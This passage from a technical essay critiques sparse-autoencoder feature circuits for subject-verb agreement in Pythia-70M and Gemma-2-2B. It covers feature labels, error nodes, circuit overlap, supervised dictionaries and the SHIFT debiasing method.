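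### Different words, different features

A circuit can also miss features because it averages over many inputs. For example, in a spelling experiment on a small Gemma model, researchers used prompts that gave the first letters of two words and then asked for the first letter of a third, which always began with "E". They measured how much each feature in a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 5 raised the score of "E" above the average score of the other letters.

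Averaged over 5,000 prompts, two features had effects about ten times as large as those of any other. A small circuit would naturally keep these two. But on about 20% of prompts, including one with the word piece "Env", another feature had the largest effect.

Those other features were not near-copies of the main two. Only 6% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with either main feature, compared with nearly a quarter of all features, roughly the share expected from random directions. The experiment covers one task and one layer, and it counts a failure whenever another feature ranks first. It doesn't test whether the two-feature circuit would get the letter wrong.

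The same thing could happen with agreement, because Marks and colleagues also select nodes by their average effect. If agreement depends mainly on "plural noun" features for "girls" but on a more specific feature for "secretaries", the specific feature's average effect may be too small for it to be included in the circuit. This might be why the Gemma-2-2B circuit that the AI Safety Camp team tested worked on about half of the sentences and failed on the rest.

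### Are the labels right?

Marks and colleagues label a feature by looking at the text that activates it and the tokens it affects, and they acknowledge that different people may choose different labels. When raters scored features for interpretability, the agreement features averaged 62.3 out of 100, compared with 52.8 for random features and 81.5 for features from a circuit for classifying people's professions. This suggests that the agreement labels are less reliable than the profession labels, although the raters' tendency to overlook grammar may explain part of the difference.

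The label "clause detector" may leave out what makes a feature useful for agreement. A feature that responds the same way to "that" after "girl" and after "girls" has an indirect effect of zero, so a pure detector of relative clauses could never enter the circuit. The Pythia-70M circuit includes five features at "that", so their activations must also depend on the subject's number. Perhaps they fire more strongly after a plural subject. Recording their activations on the singular and plural versions of each sentence would show whether they do.

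Hanna and Mueller went further and tested whether their labels predicted the effects of changing the features. Pythia-70M normally prefers a comma after "After the politician signed the bill". They made three changes:

- At "bill", they set the features for subjects to a high value and those for objects to zero.
- At "signed", they set the features for the end of a clause to a high value.
- At "bill", they set those same end-of-clause features to zero.

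The model now assigned "was" the higher probability, as expected from the labels. Changing the same number of random features had no such effect. The opposite changes worked on "The guitarist knew the song", and both results held up on a larger set of about 15,900 sentences.

This is better evidence than a label alone, but it's a little circular because Hanna and Mueller had selected the features for their effect on this same choice. Turning up those that favor "was" and turning off those that favor the comma would probably reverse the preference whatever their labels were. A harder test would include control features with equally large effects but different labels.

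The circuit's features have some independent support. Researchers trained a probe on parsed sentences to predict the grammatical relation between two words, then looked for the features that most influenced the probe. In layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, these included 35–45% of the circuit's features, compared with almost none expected by chance.

An intervention can also reverse a model's preference between two tokens while making its output incoherent. In Gemma-2-2B, the intervention on "The guitarist knew the song" made the full stop more likely than "was", but the full stop had a probability of only 0.4% and "was" one in a billion. The model probably favoured an unrelated continuation. Tests of agreement labels should therefore report the probabilities of both verb forms as well as the difference between them.

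### Error nodes labelled by position

Error nodes have no labels of their own, so Marks and colleagues group them by their position in the circuit or by the nodes around them, and leave them ungrouped when the right group is unclear. For example, an error node at "girls" can appear under "noun number detection" because the features around it detect number.

An error node with a large effect at "girls" must differ between "girl" and "girls" in some way that affects which verb form the model predicts, but the node's position doesn't show what that difference is.

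Grouping errors with features makes the diagram easier to read, but it also makes the algorithm look better supported than it is. In the Pythia-70M circuit, 17 error nodes fit the algorithm only because of where they are. The features were labeled by looking at the text that activates them, but doing the same for these error nodes could not have shown whether they contradict the algorithm.

### What the overlap between circuits shows

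The circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase share over 85% of their features in both models, including many that respond to both kinds of phrase. They overlap less with the circuits for sentences in which the subject comes right before the verb, which fits the two mechanisms that Finlayson and colleagues found in GPT-2.

This is good evidence that the models don't learn a separate set of detectors for each structure. The exact percentage is harder to interpret, especially for Gemma-2-2B, where the node threshold was 0.073 for the relative clause but 0.5 for the prepositional phrase. The two circuits may therefore differ greatly in size. If one had 150 features and the other 60, with 52 in common, the shared features would make up 87% of the smaller circuit but only 35% of the larger.

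In Pythia-70M, both circuits use a threshold of 0.1, so the comparison is fairer. But the model's two circuits without an intervening phrase use a stricter threshold of 0.2, which may explain some of their lower overlap.

It would also help to know how much an agreement circuit overlaps with circuits for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani tested six tasks, none of them agreement, and found that the tasks' circuits of attention heads and MLPs shared many components. With one discovery method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit.

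Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but varied between examples. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of each example's circuit. Li and Subramani also have preliminary evidence that feature circuits do no better than either type. A circuit that predicts something other than agreement from the same nouns would show how much of the 85% is specific to agreement.

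Two circuits with little overlap may still work the same way. In the agreement experiment of Bayat Makou and colleagues, circuits with different edges retained an average of 89.5–93.8% of the model's accuracy, depending on the model.

Overlap in error nodes is very weak evidence that two circuits use the same signal. Each component has only one error node at each token position, so two circuits can easily include the same node even if its contents are unrelated. Suppose the change from singular to plural moves an error by (0, 1) in a sentence with a relative clause and by (1, 0) in one with a prepositional phrase. Both circuits contain the same error node, but the two changes are perpendicular. This can't happen with a feature, because its direction is the same in every sentence.

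Researchers could compare the average direction of the change in the two structures, or patch the change from one structure into the other. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* reports a similar experiment with its neurons and attention head. Activations from one sentence structure could control agreement in another, although those from simple sentences worked less well. If error nodes behaved the same way, they would probably carry the same signal for number in both structures.

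A circuit found in one model may not apply to another model, or even to the same model at another stage of training. Pythia-1B chose the right verb in 99% of test pairs after 2,000 training steps and in 95% at the end of training. In between, the main route for information about the subject's number moved from two attention heads in layer 15 to one in layer 13.

### A supervised dictionary as a reference point

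When features explain little without the errors, the SAE may have failed to learn the right directions, or no small set of directions may be enough. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) offer a way to separate these possibilities in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They build a dictionary by hand for the task of choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence, and compare SAEs with it.

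Each direction in this supervised dictionary is an average activation for one known property minus the overall average. For agreement, the plural direction would be

u_plural = (average activation for plural subjects) − (average activation for all subjects)

Suppose the activation is (1, 0.2) for a singular subject and (3, 1.2) for a plural one, and the sensitivity of the agreement metric is (0.5, 1). The average activation is (2, 0.7), and subtracting it from each activation gives the directions u_singular = (−1, −0.5) and u_plural = (1, 0.5). Added back to the average, these directions reproduce both activations exactly, so they capture the full effect of 2.0. An SAE whose only feature is (1, 0) captures 1.0 and leaves the other 1.0 in its error. This error is a failure of the SAE, since a dictionary can represent the number signal in this example.

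Makelov and colleagues run two tests on the dictionaries. For sufficiency, they replace activations with their reconstructions and measure how much of the model's logit difference remains. For necessity, they remove the reconstruction and keep only the average activation plus the error. If D is the average logit difference, the score is

necessity = 1 − |D(average + error) − D(average)| / |D(full model) − D(average)|

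A score of 1 means that adding the errors to the averages restores none of the lost performance. If D were 3.3 for the full model, 0.3 with averages alone and 1.8 with averages plus errors, the score would be 0.5, because the errors would restore half of the lost performance.

The supervised dictionary and the SAEs trained only on sentences from the task did well on both tests, while SAEs trained on general text did poorly on both. The poor necessity scores mean that the general SAEs' errors could support much of the task without the features. In the agreement result, by contrast, ablating a few features removed the model's performance despite the errors. The tests aren't directly comparable, because Makelov and colleagues replaced the activations of one group of attention heads at a time in GPT-2 small.

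For agreement, a supervised dictionary would provide a benchmark for the faithfulness of a circuit without error nodes. If known directions for number and sentence structure gave a faithfulness of 0.9 and SAE features gave 0.3, better SAEs should be able to close most of the gap. If both gave 0.3, the problem would be more fundamental than SAE quality, or the researchers would have chosen the wrong properties. Makelov and colleagues found that the choice of properties was crucial, and a supervised dictionary can't reveal a property that nobody thought of.

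### A partial circuit can still be useful

A circuit can be useful without being complete. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by recognising gender. They found a circuit of 67 features, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. They call this method SHIFT, for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming.

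They tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The gender column shows how often its answers matched the person's gender, so 50% means no reliance on gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features ablated, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
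| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Ablating 55 random features changed almost nothing. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating 43 of 46 features also reduced the match with gender to about 50%, but profession accuracy reached only 76%. It rose to 95% after the researchers retrained the classifier, again on the biased data.

The method works as long as people can find and recognise the features that carry the unwanted signal. They don't need a circuit that reproduces the classifier's whole performance, and they need to know what is in the reconstruction errors only if those errors carry enough of the unwanted signal to undo the edit.

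The task may have been too easy, however. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* shows that ablating just ten embedding features, which mostly respond to individual words, raised accuracy to 85.6% overall and 72.3% for the worst group. Deleting gendered words from the training data and training a new classifier on an earlier layer gave 93.7% and 89.2%. The post attributes this to the dataset and doesn't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. Deleting words also requires knowing in advance that gender is the problem, whereas inspecting a circuit could reveal a problem nobody had suspected.

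Researchers could put agreement circuits to a similar practical test. The models sometimes choose the wrong verb form because of an attractor, as in "The key to the cabinets are". If researchers could use a labelled circuit to find a few features that cause these mistakes, and ablating those features fixed the mistakes without harming other predictions, the circuit would be useful even with a faithfulness of 0.21.
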